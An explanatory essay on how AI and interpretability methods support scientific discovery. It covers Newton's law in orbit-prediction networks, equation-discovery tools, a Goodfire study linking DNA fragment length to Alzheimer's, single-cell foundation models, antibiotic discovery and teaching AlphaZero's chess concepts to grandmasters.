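Using the coordinates themselves avoids the problem but lets small errors build up over a long trajectory, because the network uses its own earlier predictions as input. Eventually the predicted planet falls into the sun or flies away. To prevent this, Liu and colleagues added random noise to the earlier positions during training, but not to the correct answer. With a suitable amount of noise, continuous coordinates gave better predictions than bins for every amount of training data they tried.

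This network still didn't represent forces precisely. Liu and colleagues then changed how many past positions it could use (its context length) and trained linear probes to read two kinds of quantity from its activations.

| Quantity | R² with a context of 2 | R² with a context of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Force on the planet | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| Size and shape of the ellipse | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

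The network with a long context represented Kepler's ellipses, while the one with a short context represented Newton's forces. The long-context network also predicted more accurately, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. A scientist choosing between them by accuracy would therefore have chosen the one with the poorer representation of the force.

The probes show that the short-context network encodes the force, but not that it uses the force to make predictions. It probably does, since Newton's method needs the force and the network has little else to work with. Liu and colleagues didn't test this by erasing the force from the activations. They also didn't repeat the fine-tuning experiments of Vafa's team, so we don't yet know whether Liu's network would apply Newton's law to a new task.

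### How much physics the researchers supplied

Continuous coordinates build in the assumption that nearby points are similar, which holds for most physical systems. The noise adds no assumption specific to orbits. The context length of two adds a much stronger one, that a planet's future depends only on its current position and velocity. This is a central part of Newtonian mechanics, and it leaves the network with only the force to find.

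This is still less help than earlier systems received. Vafa and colleagues mention a 2023 experiment in which Lemos and colleagues recovered the law of gravity from orbits, using a network with Newton's laws of motion built in. Liu and colleagues call their own assumptions minimal, and they are minimal compared with building in Newton's laws.

But their problem was also easier than the original one. Every orbit in their data had the same value of GM, whereas Vafa's team varied the sun's mass between 0.5 and 5 units. Two positions give a planet's velocity, but it takes at least three to work out how strongly the sun is pulling on it, so a context of two would have been too short for the original problem.

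Scientists studying an unknown phenomenon wouldn't know the right context length in advance. They could try many lengths, but choosing by accuracy would have led them to the long one here. They would also have to know what to probe for, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. The experiment shows that an ordinary transformer can represent a physical law if the training favours it, but Liu and colleagues recognised the law because they already knew it.

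### Searching for a formula

Some methods avoid probing by producing an equation directly. One is PySR, Miles Cranmer's symbolic regression software, which Vafa's team used. It represents each formula as a tree of variables, constants and operations, and improves a population of formulas by a process modelled on evolution. It picks a formula that does well in a small random group, changes one of its parts or combines it with another formula, and adjusts the constants to fit the data. It then removes weaker or older formulas and repeats the process many thousands of times.

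Longer formulas can nearly always fit the data better, if only by fitting the noise. PySR therefore keeps the best formula it has found at each level of complexity. One way to choose among them is to ask how much each extra piece reduces the error:

score = ln(previous error / new error) / (added complexity).

Suppose a search on force data produces the following formulas, in units where G is 1. The errors are invented, and complexity counts every variable, constant and operation.

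| Formula | Complexity | Error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 | 1 | 1 | – |
| 1/r² | 4 | 0.4 | 0.31 |
| m₁m₂/r² | 6 | 0.001 | 3.00 |
| m₁m₂/r² + 0.01 sin(r) | 11 | 0.0009 | 0.02 |

The last formula has the smallest error, but its sine term adds five pieces and hardly improves the fit, so Newton's law has the best score. The search doesn't try every formula and can miss the right one, so researchers usually run it several times. They also have to supply suitable operations and variables. Vafa's team gave PySR the true masses and distances, which made its problem much easier than Newton's.

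When a scientist applies PySR to a network's predictions, as Vafa's team did, the resulting formula summarises the network, whereas a formula fitted to measurements is a hypothesis about nature.

### Sparse regression over a library of terms

SINDy, which Steven Brunton, Joshua Proctor and Nathan Kutz introduced in 2016, searches a much smaller space. The user lists terms that might appear in the equation for a system's rate of change, and the method looks for a combination of a few of them. In matrix form,

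dX/dt ≈ Θ(X) Ξ,

where Θ(X) contains the value of every library term at every measurement and Ξ contains the unknown coefficients. The method fits all the coefficients, deletes the terms whose coefficients are small, fits the rest again and repeats until nothing more drops out.

Suppose a population of x million bacteria grows at a rate of 5x − x² million a day. A biologist who doesn't know this formula measures the growth rate at four population sizes, with errors of 0.1.

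| Population x | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True growth | 4 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| Measured growth | 4.1 | 5.9 | 6.1 | 3.9 |

She chooses a library of three terms: a constant, x and x². An ordinary least-squares fit gives

dx/dt = 0.10 + 4.96x − 1.00x².

If she deletes any term with a coefficient below 0.2 in magnitude, the constant disappears. A second fit gives 5.05x − 1.02x², which has the right form and nearly the right coefficients.

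Noise can easily spoil this result. If the errors are ten times larger, with the same signs, the measurements become 5, 5, 7 and 3, and the first fit is

dx/dt = 1.0 + 4.6x − 1.0x².

The constant now implies that bacteria appear at a steady rate even in an empty dish. No threshold can remove this false constant and keep the true x² term, because their coefficients are equally large. Real growth rates often have errors this large, since biologists usually measure the population and calculate its growth from the differences between counts. If each count may be wrong by 0.01 and the counts are 0.1 days apart, the growth rate may be wrong by 0.2. Counting ten times as often raises the possible error to 2. Researchers can smooth the data first, but too much smoothing also removes real changes.

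A missing variable causes a different failure. A pendulum passes through its lowest point moving right, then again moving left. If the data contain only its position x, the same x occurs with two opposite velocities, and no function of x can match both, however many terms it has. The user has to realise that velocity must be included as a separate variable.

A poor library is harder to notice because the equation may fit well. Suppose an enzyme processes a substance at the rate 6x/(1 + x), which levels off as the concentration x increases. At x = 1, 2 and 3 the rates are 3, 4 and 4.5. A library of powers of x can match all three exactly:

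1.5 + 1.75x − 0.25x².

At x = 10 this equation gives a rate of −6, while the true rate is about 5.5. SINDy could have found the correct law if the library had contained the term x/(1 + x), but a user who knows to include that term has already guessed most of the law's form.

### Training models around mechanisms

Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026) point out in *From Observation to Insight* that equation-discovery methods have mostly rediscovered known laws in isolated physical systems. They propose Mechanistic World Models, which would find the variables as well as the equations and reuse what they learn in one system to explain another. A world model here is one that predicts how an environment will change, including after an action.

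In their design, a mechanism is a function with labelled slots for its inputs and outputs. For example, a gravity mechanism might have input slots for two masses and a distance, and an output slot for a force. The model could fill the slots with the sun and the Earth in one system, and the Earth and the moon in another. It would learn a new solar system by working out which objects go in which slots, without learning gravity again.

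Posner and colleagues would train the whole model to minimise

Ω_p + Ω_c + Σ L_pred,

where L_pred is the prediction error in each environment, Ω_p penalises complicated variables and mechanisms, and Ω_c rewards reusing the same mechanisms across environments. The two extra terms are meant to supply what prediction error lacks. In the orbit experiment, a separate rule for every galaxy would be expensive, and one law that covers them all would be cheap.

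They argue that researchers can't count on extracting mechanisms from a trained model, because ordinary training may never put them there. Their starkest example is the failure on orbits. The reply by Liu and colleagues weakens that example, since an ordinary transformer came to represent forces without any library of mechanisms. However, this happened only after Liu and colleagues changed the training, which fits the broader argument.

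Nobody has built a complete Mechanistic World Model, and the paper reports no experiments. It compares ten existing methods on six properties, such as whether they discover variables, learn mechanisms and scale, and none has all six. DreamCoder, for instance, builds a growing library of small, reusable programs, but it needs symbolic inputs and has worked only on fairly simple problems. COMET learns modules that compete to explain how objects move, and it can recombine them in new environments, but so far it handles only interactions between pairs of objects.

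Combining such methods would be difficult because the parts depend on each other. A model can't test whether a variable is useful until it has a mechanism that uses it, and it can't learn the mechanism without the variable. Posner and colleagues also lack a theory of when a model can recover the right mechanisms if it has data on only part of a system, which is the usual situation in science. They accept that larger predictive models might develop some of these abilities without being specially designed for them. The proposal is clear about what such a model should do, but there isn't yet any evidence that the full design would work better than ordinary training.

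### Using AI to write scientific models

Another approach is to have an AI system write the kind of model that scientists write. Macke, Gedon and Wahl (2026) discuss this approach in *Teaching AI to build scientific models*, an essay on Anthropic's website. According to a Russian news summary, *ИИ научился самостоятельно создавать научные модели*, they divide scientific modelling into building a model, fitting its parameters and interpreting the result.

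Their example is the model of nerve impulses that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley developed in 1951. To match the measurements, one variable in the equations had to be raised to the fourth power. Hodgkin and Huxley suggested that several charged particles had to move before a channel in the cell membrane could open. If each of four particles is in the right place with probability n, independently of the others, all four are in the right place with probability n⁴. Decades later, biologists found that a related potassium channel has four identical parts around a central pore.

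Hodgkin and Huxley warned at the time that the equation's success was no evidence for the mechanism they had in mind. The equation had pointed towards a real mechanism, but biologists had to examine the channels directly to find that out.

AI has made the most progress with fitting a model's parameters. Researchers run the model about 100,000 times with different parameter values, then train a network to work backwards from the results to the values that could have produced them. The network can then analyse a new experiment in seconds. It gives a range of plausible values instead of a single best one, which is useful because different values can fit the same data but make different predictions.

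Wahl, Schenk and colleagues (2026), in *A Probabilistic Framework for LLM-Based Model Discovery*, extend this idea from settings to whole models. Their program, ModelSMC, looks for models m that are probable given the data:

p(m | data) ∝ p(data | m) p(m).

ModelSMC keeps a population of candidate models, each written as computer code. In each round, if too few candidates hold most of the total weight, it discards those with little weight. A language model then rewrites some of the remaining programs, using feedback on earlier versions. ModelSMC runs the new programs and weights each by p(data | m), the probability that model m would produce the observed data.

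This probability is an average over all the parameter values a model allows, which penalises models that could fit almost anything. For example, if one model gives equal probability to two outcomes and another to ten, an outcome both allow has probability 0.5 under the first and 0.1 under the second, so the less flexible model gets five times the weight.

Wahl and colleagues report competitive results on synthetic problems and accurate, interpretable models for real data from neuroscience and pharmacology. They also prove that an idealised version of the method finds the correct distribution of models as the population grows, but this guarantee does not extend to the working version, which has to estimate the probabilities.

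The p(m) in the formula also calls for caution because it depends on which programs the language model tends to write, and language models are trained on a great deal of published science. A language model that produces a known mechanism may have reproduced it from its training data. According to the news summary of the Tübingen essay, researchers have mostly tested such systems on problems with known answers, and there is little evidence so far that they succeed on new phenomena.

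### Letting models disagree about an intervention

Macke and colleagues propose keeping several models that fit the data and comparing what they predict after an intervention. Scientists have better reason to trust a prediction when the models agree on it, and any disagreement points to an experiment worth doing.

Suppose the biologist has established that the bacterial population, x, grows at the rate 5x − x², and she has two explanations. In the first, the bacteria are running out of food. There are 5 − x units of food left, and the growth rate is the remaining food multiplied by the population, or (5 − x)x. In the second, the bacteria have plenty of food but poison each other with x units of waste, which also gives a growth rate of (5 − x)x. The two models make identical predictions for any undisturbed dish, so SINDy would return the same equation for both.

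At x = 4, both models predict a growth rate of 4. If the biologist adds two units of food, the food model predicts that the growth rate will rise to 3 × 4 = 12, while the waste model predicts no change. One measurement after adding food can therefore tell the models apart, which no number of measurements on undisturbed dishes could do. She should add the food in concentrated form, because extra liquid would also dilute the waste.

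The method can compare only models that a person or program has proposed. If the bacteria stop growing for a third reason, both models may predict the experiment incorrectly, and their predictions may even agree. ModelSMC could also eliminate the model with the right mechanism over a small difference in fit, before anyone compares the models' predictions about interventions. It multiplies probabilities across observations, so a model that assigns each of 200 observations a 5% higher probability than its rival does ends up with about 17,000 times the weight. The Tübingen essay proposes the approach but doesn't demonstrate it.

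Other researchers have begun to automate the choice of experiment. *NeuronDiscover* (Xie, 2026) addresses a complication missing from the bacteria example. When a simulation disagrees with a measurement, the proposed mechanism may be wrong or the simulation may be inaccurate, and with few measurements it can be hard to tell which. The system accounts for both possibilities and selects experiments that should distinguish between them.

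In simulated brain tissue, the system had to work out how fluid carries a tracer. With 16 experiments, it settled an average of 4.0 relationships, compared with 3.4 for the best alternative. About 5% of the relationships it supported were false. It also did better than the alternative on archived recordings of neurons (1.94 against 1.53). The correct answers in the brain-tissue test came from a more detailed simulation, so these results don't show how well the system would choose experiments on living tissue.

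## Finding biological hypotheses inside trained models

Physicists already knew Newton's law, so they could see that the orbit network had not learned it. Biologists who look inside a trained model usually have no known answer to compare it with. They hope to find a new hypothesis, which they then have to test.

Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* follows nearly all of this route, from a model that detects Alzheimer's disease in blood samples to a hypothesis about the length of DNA fragments. Goodfire develops interpretability tools, and its partner Prima Mente, which built the model, is developing diagnostic tests, so both companies benefit if the hypothesis looks good.

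### A model trained on DNA fragments

When cells die, pieces of their DNA end up in the blood. DNA winds around spools of protein called nucleosomes, and enzymes tend to cut it between the spools, so the most common fragments are about 167 base pairs long. That is the 147 base pairs around one spool plus a short linker. The fragments also carry methyl groups, chemical tags that help control which genes a cell uses. Different types of cell have different patterns of tags, so a blood sample contains clues about which cells have been dying and how.

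One version of Prima Mente's model, Pleiades, has 7 billion weights. Its training data contained 1.9 trillion tokens, each standing for a letter of DNA or a methyl group. According to *Generating and decoding methylated DNA with a Human Epigenetic Foundation Model*, this version did better than two smaller ones at tasks such as predicting which stretches of DNA regulate genes.

Prima Mente trained a classifier on top of Pleiades to detect Alzheimer's. The data came from 81 people in an Oxford University study. About half had an Alzheimer's diagnosis, and the patients and controls were similar in age and sex. Each sample contained millions of fragments, and the team kept those from regions of the genome where methylation differs between the relevant cell types. Pleiades converts each fragment into a list of numbers. The classifier combines these lists into one summary for each region, then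 combines the region summaries into one for each person and uses that to make its prediction.

### From nine features to fragment length

Earlier research had linked Alzheimer's to changes in methylation, and Goodfire expected the classifier to rely mostly on methylation. Goodfire's probes accurately recovered methylation and fragment length from the last layer of Pleiades, but recovered less about where in the genome a fragment came from.

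The probes showed what information was available to the classifier, which may be more than it used. Hu and colleagues describe the same gap in human vision. Researchers can use activity in many parts of the visual system to work out what category of object a person is looking at, but only some of that activity predicts how the person will categorise the object.

Goodfire therefore trained a sparse autoencoder on the same layer and used gradients to estimate how much each feature contributed to the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine correlated strongly with fragment length. A second autoencoder might not have produced the same nine, since Hu and colleagues report that individual features can differ between training runs. But the conclusion about length doesn't depend much on the exact list, because all nine features supported it.

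Goodfire also reduced the last layer's representation of each fragment to three dimensions and found that fragments of increasing length traced a U-shaped curve. The curve bent differently at certain lengths, including 167 base pairs, and Goodfire suggests that Pleiades represents these lengths more precisely. This evidence is hard to weigh because Goodfire describes the curvature at 167 base pairs as a minimum in one passage and a peak in another.

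Everything so far is about the model. The corresponding claim about the disease is that Alzheimer's changes the lengths of DNA fragments in the blood. Anyone with suitable blood samples can test that claim without Pleiades.

### A simple classifier and a small test

Goodfire calculated seven measures of fragment length, such as the average and the share of very short fragments, in each of 354 regions, for a total of 2,478 candidate measures. It replaced the raw values with rankings within each person to reduce differences between batches of samples.

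With so many candidates and only 81 people, some useless measures will separate patients from controls by luck, about 25 of them if the rate is one in a hundred. Goodfire repeated its selection on 100 random resamples of the training group and kept the 11 measures that were selected in at least 90 of them. This removes measures that depend on one or two unusual people, but a coincidence that runs through the whole group can survive, because every resample draws on the same 81 people.

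The result on new people is therefore the one that matters. Goodfire fitted a logistic regression, a simple model with one weight per input, to the 11 measures and tested it on 25 people from a separate group, OPTIMA. These people differed from the first group mainly in age and in how doctors had diagnosed them.

Goodfire reports the results as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. If no two people get the same score, this is

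AUROC = P(a random patient scores higher than a random control).

Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. If 12 of the 25 people were patients, for example, there would be 12 × 13 = 156 patient-control pairs, and an AUROC of 0.78 would mean the model ranked about 122 of them correctly. A doctor can't work out from the AUROC alone how many people the test would diagnose correctly, because that also depends on the cut-off score and on how common the disease is.

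Goodfire ran the same procedure on methylation and on estimates of which cell types the fragments came from, the two kinds of evidence that earlier studies had used.

| Measures in the simple classifier | AUROC on the 25 new people | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Cell types of origin | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| Fragment length and methylation | 0.84 | 0.67–0.99 |
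| Fragment length and cell types | 0.83 | 0.65–0.96 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

The interval for fragment length excludes 0.5, so the classifier probably did better than guessing. It's less clear that fragment length beats methylation, because the two intervals overlap from 0.56 to 0.79. The classifiers scored the same 25 people, so an interval for the difference between them would be the most useful figure, but Goodfire doesn't give one. A larger test would narrow the intervals, but only with the square root of the number of people, so making them four times narrower would take about 400 people.

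Goodfire also tried its final classifier on people with Parkinson's disease, where it did no better than chance (0.51, with an interval of 0.41 to 0.62). Goodfire thinks this may mean the pattern is specific to Alzheimer's, but the classifier could also have failed because the samples came from a different source. A study that collected blood in the same way from people with either disease could distinguish between these explanations.

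### Other reasons for a difference in fragment length

Goodfire warns that fragment length may predict Alzheimer's either because it tracks the disease or because it correlates with something else, such as how the samples were collected. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Circulating Cell-free DNA Fragmentomics Detection and Beyond*, report that the type of collection tube and the delay before processing both affect fragment lengths. In one common type of tube, white blood cells release more of their own DNA when processing is delayed. Eating can also affect fragment lengths. In healthy people, the share of short fragments rose within 30 minutes of a meal, and the trend had reversed after two hours.

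Suppose the patients in a study gave blood after breakfast and the healthy volunteers gave it fasting. A classifier could then score well by detecting who had eaten, even if the groups were matched for age and sex. Testing it on a second group gives some protection, since another clinic may have a different routine, but less against differences that accompany dementia everywhere, such as medication or other illnesses. Medina, Vulpescu and colleagues (2026) studied 1,576 people and found that fragment patterns could also reveal liver disease.

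The hypothesis was also less new than Goodfire's title implies. Liu and colleagues describe an earlier exploratory study in which Alzheimer's patients had about as much DNA in their blood as healthy people of similar age, but lower concentrations of fragments around 166 and 500 base pairs. However, *Advancing Personalized Medicine in Alzheimer’s Disease* reports a median fragment length of 167 base pairs in 35 patients and 165 in 35 controls, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This doesn't contradict Goodfire, whose measures concern particular regions of the genome, because a change in the share of short fragments in a few regions could leave the overall median unchanged.

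The best support comes from a much larger study that didn't involve Pleiades. *Genomic and fragmentomic landscapes of cell-free DNA in aging and disease* covers 1,446 people and reports that fragment patterns detected Alzheimer's in a group of 645. It didn't test Goodfire's 11 measures, and it also found that fragment sizes change with age and that vascular and inflammatory diseases alter the patterns. But it supports the general idea more strongly than data from 25 people could. It also shows that scientists could reach the idea without interpreting a model, so interpretability can at most have led Goodfire to it sooner.

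Goodfire says that validation in larger groups is under way, but no results seem to be public. The trade magazine GEN reports that Pleiades is part of a live clinical study at 15 UK sites. It also reports an 89% success rate for detecting early Alzheimer's and Parkinson's, which rose to 97% when Prima Mente added protein markers. Those figures are for the full model. If they hold up, they will show that Pleiades is reliable, but not that fragment length makes it reliable or that Alzheimer's causes the difference in length.

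An experiment on the disease itself is harder to arrange. Researchers could grow brain or immune cells in conditions that imitate Alzheimer's and see whether the DNA they shed breaks into shorter pieces. They could also follow healthy people for years, collecting every blood sample the same way, and check whether the fragments change before symptoms appear.

### Known biology in single-cell models

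Goodfire found one claim in one model, while other researchers have asked whether biological models contain a whole causal network of which genes switch which others on and off. They have mostly studied Geneformer and scGPT, two foundation models each trained on gene activity in about 30 million individual cells.

Cells control many of their genes through proteins called transcription factors. Suppose factor X switches on genes Y and Z. Y and Z will be active in the same cells, a relationship biologists call co-expression, so a model can use Y to fill in a missing value for Z. But blocking Y does not affect Z, while blocking X lowers both. A model can predict missing values fairly well from co-expression without containing any information about what X does.

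Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, looked for both kinds of knowledge. He trained a sparse autoencoder on each layer of the two models, which produced about 107,000 features. He compared Geneformer's features with an experiment in which other researchers had reduced the activity of one gene at a time in living leukaemia cells. His main percentages measure quite different things.

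| Result | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 52.4% (Geneformer), 31.0% (scGPT) | Features whose 20 most strongly activating genes overlap with at least one known group of genes more than chance would predict |
| 92% (Geneformer) | Genes, out of 100, that changed the activity of at least one feature when researchers turned them down |
| 6.2% (Geneformer) | Transcription factors, 3 out of 48, for which the features that changed matched the factor's known targets |

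The first test is lenient because a feature needed only one match in any of the five large databases Kendiukhov used. Genes that do the same job are often active together, so a feature that groups genes by shared activity can also pass.

The features affect Geneformer's output. Kendiukhov switched off 50 well-annotated features one at a time, and the median feature had 2.36 times as much effect on the genes in its matching group as on other genes. In scGPT the ratio was 0.98, which indicates no such preference, but he had to use placeholder values for gene activity in that model, and this may have hidden one.

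The last two rows of the table show that nearly every intervention changed something inside Geneformer, but the change was seldom related to the genes that the factor controls. Kendiukhov had set 30% as the threshold for success.

The score may have been low because he trained the autoencoders on a single type of cell, in which many transcription factors do little. As a control, he retrained them on a mixture that included immune, kidney and lung cells. The number of successful factors rose from 3 out of 48 to 5 (10.4%), but none of the original three was among the five. Autoencoders that were better at finding real knowledge should have kept most of the earlier successes, so the increase looks like chance.

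Kendiukhov concludes that the limitation lies in Geneformer. His control makes one alternative explanation unlikely, but the database of known targets is far from complete, so some correct responses may have counted as failures. He also had only 20 cells for each gene. A result of 3 out of 48 factors is compatible with a true rate of about 1% to 17%. Even the top of that range is well below 30%, so the negative result seems sound for Geneformer, though the exact percentage is unreliable. He didn't run this test on scGPT.

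In a follow-up, *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026), Kendiukhov switched off features in one layer and recorded what happened in later ones. A feature for DNA damage affected another damage feature several layers on, which in turn affected a feature for the checkpoint before cell division. This chain looks convincing because real cells also detect damage before they stop dividing. But layers are steps in a calculation, so their order doesn't establish the order of events in a cell, and co-expression could also produce such a chain. When Kendiukhov compared the effects with experiments on genes, their direction was right 56.4% of the time, not much better than chance.

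### Attention and genes that are active together

Some biologists infer gene regulation more directly, from attention weights. If a model gives gene Z a lot of weight when it processes gene X, they infer that X may regulate Z. In *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, Kendiukhov (2026) tested this inference against the same kind of experiment. For each gene whose activity researchers had reduced, he ranked the other genes by attention and measured how well the ranking identified those whose activity changed.

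| Ranking | AUROC in leukaemia cells | AUROC in retinal cells |
|---|---|---|
| Geneformer's attention | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Correlation between the two genes | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| How much each gene varies from cell to cell | 0.88 | 0.87 |

In the leukaemia cells, attention did no better than a plain correlation, which needs only a single dataset. In the retinal cells it did clearly better, so attention contains more than co-expression. In a third experiment, which raised gene expression instead of lowering it, attention did worse than correlation (0.55 against 0.65).

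The most damaging result for the attention map is in the last row, where ranking genes by variability easily beat attention. Some genes vary a lot and tend to change whatever a researcher does to the cell. The ranking is the same whichever gene the researcher turned down, so it contains no information about which gene regulates which. Adding attention to simple facts about each gene, such as its variability and average activity, didn't improve the predictions.

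Kendiukhov also tested whether Geneformer's performance depends on the attention heads whose weights best match known regulation. The model has 324 heads, each of which calculates its own set of attention weights. He switched off the 50 best-matching heads, and the AUROC barely changed (0.704 to 0.701). Switching off 20 heads at random lowered it slightly more, to 0.697. He confirmed that switching off the 50 heads changed the model's internal activity, so the intervention had not simply failed.

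These controls would be useful for any hypothesis from a model. Goodfire compared fragment length with two rival kinds of evidence, but it would also help to know how well a single crude measure performs, such as each person's overall share of short fragments. Kendiukhov's remedy for single-cell models is to include data from experiments on genes in their training, which resembles the proposals for building models around mechanisms.

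### Protein models and a new class of antibiotics

Sparse autoencoders have also recovered known biology from protein language models, which learn from sequences of amino acids much as language models learn from text. In a study described by IBM, Onkar Singh Gujral, Bonnie Berger and colleagues at MIT applied the method to a widely used model called ESM. Some features corresponded to families of related proteins and others to functions such as binding or metabolism. In every layer the team examined, the features were easier to interpret than the model's individual neurons.

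Matches with known protein families are a good check on the method, but they can't be discoveries. A feature suggests a new hypothesis when it is active on a protein whose function nobody has recorded. For example, if a feature is active on hundreds of zinc-binding proteins and one unstudied protein, a biochemist can test whether that protein binds zinc too.

In *Discovery of a structural class of antibiotics with explainable deep learning*, Felix Wong, James Collins and colleagues (2024) searched for antibiotics by testing 39,312 compounds in the laboratory to see which stopped the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus* from growing and which harmed human cells. They trained neural networks on the results and used the networks to score about 12 million other compounds.

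They then looked for the part of each promising molecule responsible for its score. Their algorithm removes pieces of the molecule and searches for a small fragment that the network still scores as a likely antibiotic. The fragment is meant to be sufficient for a high score, in the sense used earlier. Molecules that share a fragment form a candidate class.

The team tested 283 compounds on bacteria, and those that worked were concentrated in classes identified from the explanations. One class killed MRSA and other strains that resist common antibiotics, and it reduced infections in mice.

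The explanation also suggested that other molecules with the same fragment would also tend to work. Chemists can use this to look for a related compound that is safer or easier to make, which they couldn't do with only a list of scores. The explanation didn't show how the compounds kill bacteria, and studying the network further could not have established it. Experiments on the bacteria suggested that the compounds disrupt the electrochemical gradient across the cell membrane.

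### Choosing which hypotheses to test

These cases suggest four criteria for a successful hypothesis. It should be surprising, since a feature that matches a textbook only reassures people about the model. Scientists must be able to state it without mentioning the model, or they can't test it on anything else. It should hold up on new data, because a search through thousands of candidates will always turn up coincidences. It should also survive an intervention, because many real patterns aren't causal. The antibiotic class met all four criteria. The fragment-length hypothesis was somewhat surprising and has passed one small test on new people, but it hasn't yet been tested with an intervention. Most of the regulatory knowledge that people hoped to find in Geneformer did not hold up when Kendiukhov compared it with the results of interventions.

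Such tests are slow, and AI systems may soon propose hypotheses much faster than laboratories can test them. According to Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), the biggest question that research agents raise for policymakers and science funders is how to validate so many hypotheses. An explanation could therefore be very useful even if it only helps scientists decide what to test first.

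Explanations can make a laboratory's discoveries much more reliable even if most of the signals they pick out are false. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 candidate signals, of which 2% are real, and can test only 50. The test detects 80% of real signals and gives a false positive for 5% of the others. If the laboratory picks at random, it can expect about 0.8 true positives and 2.5 false ones, so about three-quarters of its apparent discoveries will be wrong. If explanations help it choose 50 signals of which 10% are real, it can expect 4 true positives and about 2.3 false ones, so nearly two-thirds of its apparent discoveries will be right.

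To find out whether explanations improve the odds of success, researchers have to test some candidates that the explanations didn't favour. Wong and colleagues could make this comparison because they tested many compounds, both inside and outside the classes they had identified. Goodfire, which calls its approach "hypothesis triage", has reported one hypothesis from one model. Nobody can calculate a success rate from one result, especially without knowing how many other models people have examined without finding anything worth publishing.

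Scientists who rank hypotheses by surprise alone will spend most of their budget on false leads, because surprising claims are usually less likely to be true. But if they rank by probability alone, they will confirm what they already believe. Cheap early tests make it less risky to pursue surprising hypotheses. Goodfire needed only existing blood data and a logistic regression to check whether fragment length was worth pursuing, and similar checks could rule out many bad ideas before anyone pays for a clinical study.

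## Passing an AI system's knowledge on to human experts

A biologist can state the fragment-length hypothesis in one sentence and test it without the model. Some of what an AI system learns may be much harder to put into words, even when nobody doubts that the system is right. Chess players have had this problem for years. The organisers of the World Computer Chess Championship ended it in October 2024 because humans could no longer beat the top programs and making them stronger had no real research value. Asimov Press' *The Legibility Problem*, an essay on AI in science, points out that players trust these programs even when they don't understand the moves. A grandmaster can tell from an engine's wins that its move is probably good, but that doesn't help her find a good move in her next game.

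Some of an engine's strength may be impossible to teach. If it wins only because it examines far more positions than a person can, there is no idea for a player to learn. But it may also combine familiar ideas in new ways, or have learned ideas that no player has had. An explanation of these ideas should be judged by what it newly enables an expert to do.

### Finding concepts in AlphaZero

Google DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for ideas in AlphaZero that grandmasters could learn.

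AlphaZero chooses a move by combining a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search through possible continuations. Schut and colleagues compared the continuation that the search preferred with others that it rejected. They assumed that some concept lay behind the preference, and that the network represented this concept as a direction v in the activations of one layer. If z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the activations after t moves of the preferred and rejected continuations, the direction has to satisfy

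v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t.

Suppose the layer had only three neurons, with activations of (5, 2, 1) and then (6, 1, 4) along the preferred continuation, and (2, 2, 3) and then (3, 4, 4) along the rejected one. Only the first neuron is at least as active in the preferred continuation as in the rejected one at both steps, so v = (1, 0, 0) satisfies the condition. The real layer had 16,384 activations, and the method favoured directions with few non-zero entries so that a concept would leave out irrelevant information. For plans that work by preventing something, the method reverses the inequality.

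A direction that separates good continuations from bad ones may not affect which moves the network chooses. To check that its method avoided this problem, the team found directions for themes that chess players already name, then pushed the network's activations along them. AlphaZero solved more puzzles on the matching theme, and the improvement was largest for the directions that had best separated positions outside the training set.

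Most of the directions were useless for teaching, because some represented ideas players already knew and others applied to only one position. The team first used only positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, one clearly stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move, and then applied two filters.

The first filter tested whether a concept could be taught to another network. For each concept, the team took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move in fewer than 20% of the relevant positions. They trained this student network on positions that illustrated the concept and tested it on new ones. As a control, they trained the same student on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The concept positions helped considerably more than the random ones. This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts.

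The second filter was novelty. The team fed the network 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from top-level human games, then counted how many independent directions each set's activations covered. The count was 8,269 for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the human games, although the human positions were slightly more varied as inputs. The team then tried to reconstruct each concept from the main directions in each set, and kept it only if AlphaZero's games gave the better reconstruction for every number of directions tried. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, so fewer than 2% of the original concepts survived both filters.

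A high novelty score doesn't prove that no human has thought of a concept. Both sets of games passed through AlphaZero's own network, so a high score means only that the concept is more typical of AlphaZero's play than of human play.

### Teaching four grandmasters

The students in the human study were four grandmasters, three of them rated between 2700 and 2800, close to the top of world chess. Each worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept at each stage. They first solved the puzzles unaided, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuation but no explanation in words, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

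Schut and colleagues report percentages, which correspond to the following numbers of puzzles.

| Grandmaster | Correct before teaching | Correct after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 52 (46%) |

In one of the puzzles, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a sensible square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, to provoke a black pawn into attacking it, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The detour loses no time, because each side makes one extra move, but the advanced pawn leaves Black's king weaker. In one continuation, that weakness makes a later queen sacrifice work. Players have long used bishops to provoke weaknesses, so any novelty is in the connection to the sacrifice. The grandmaster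 called the move clever after seeing the continuation. The grandmaster had solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before the teaching and solved two of four afterwards.

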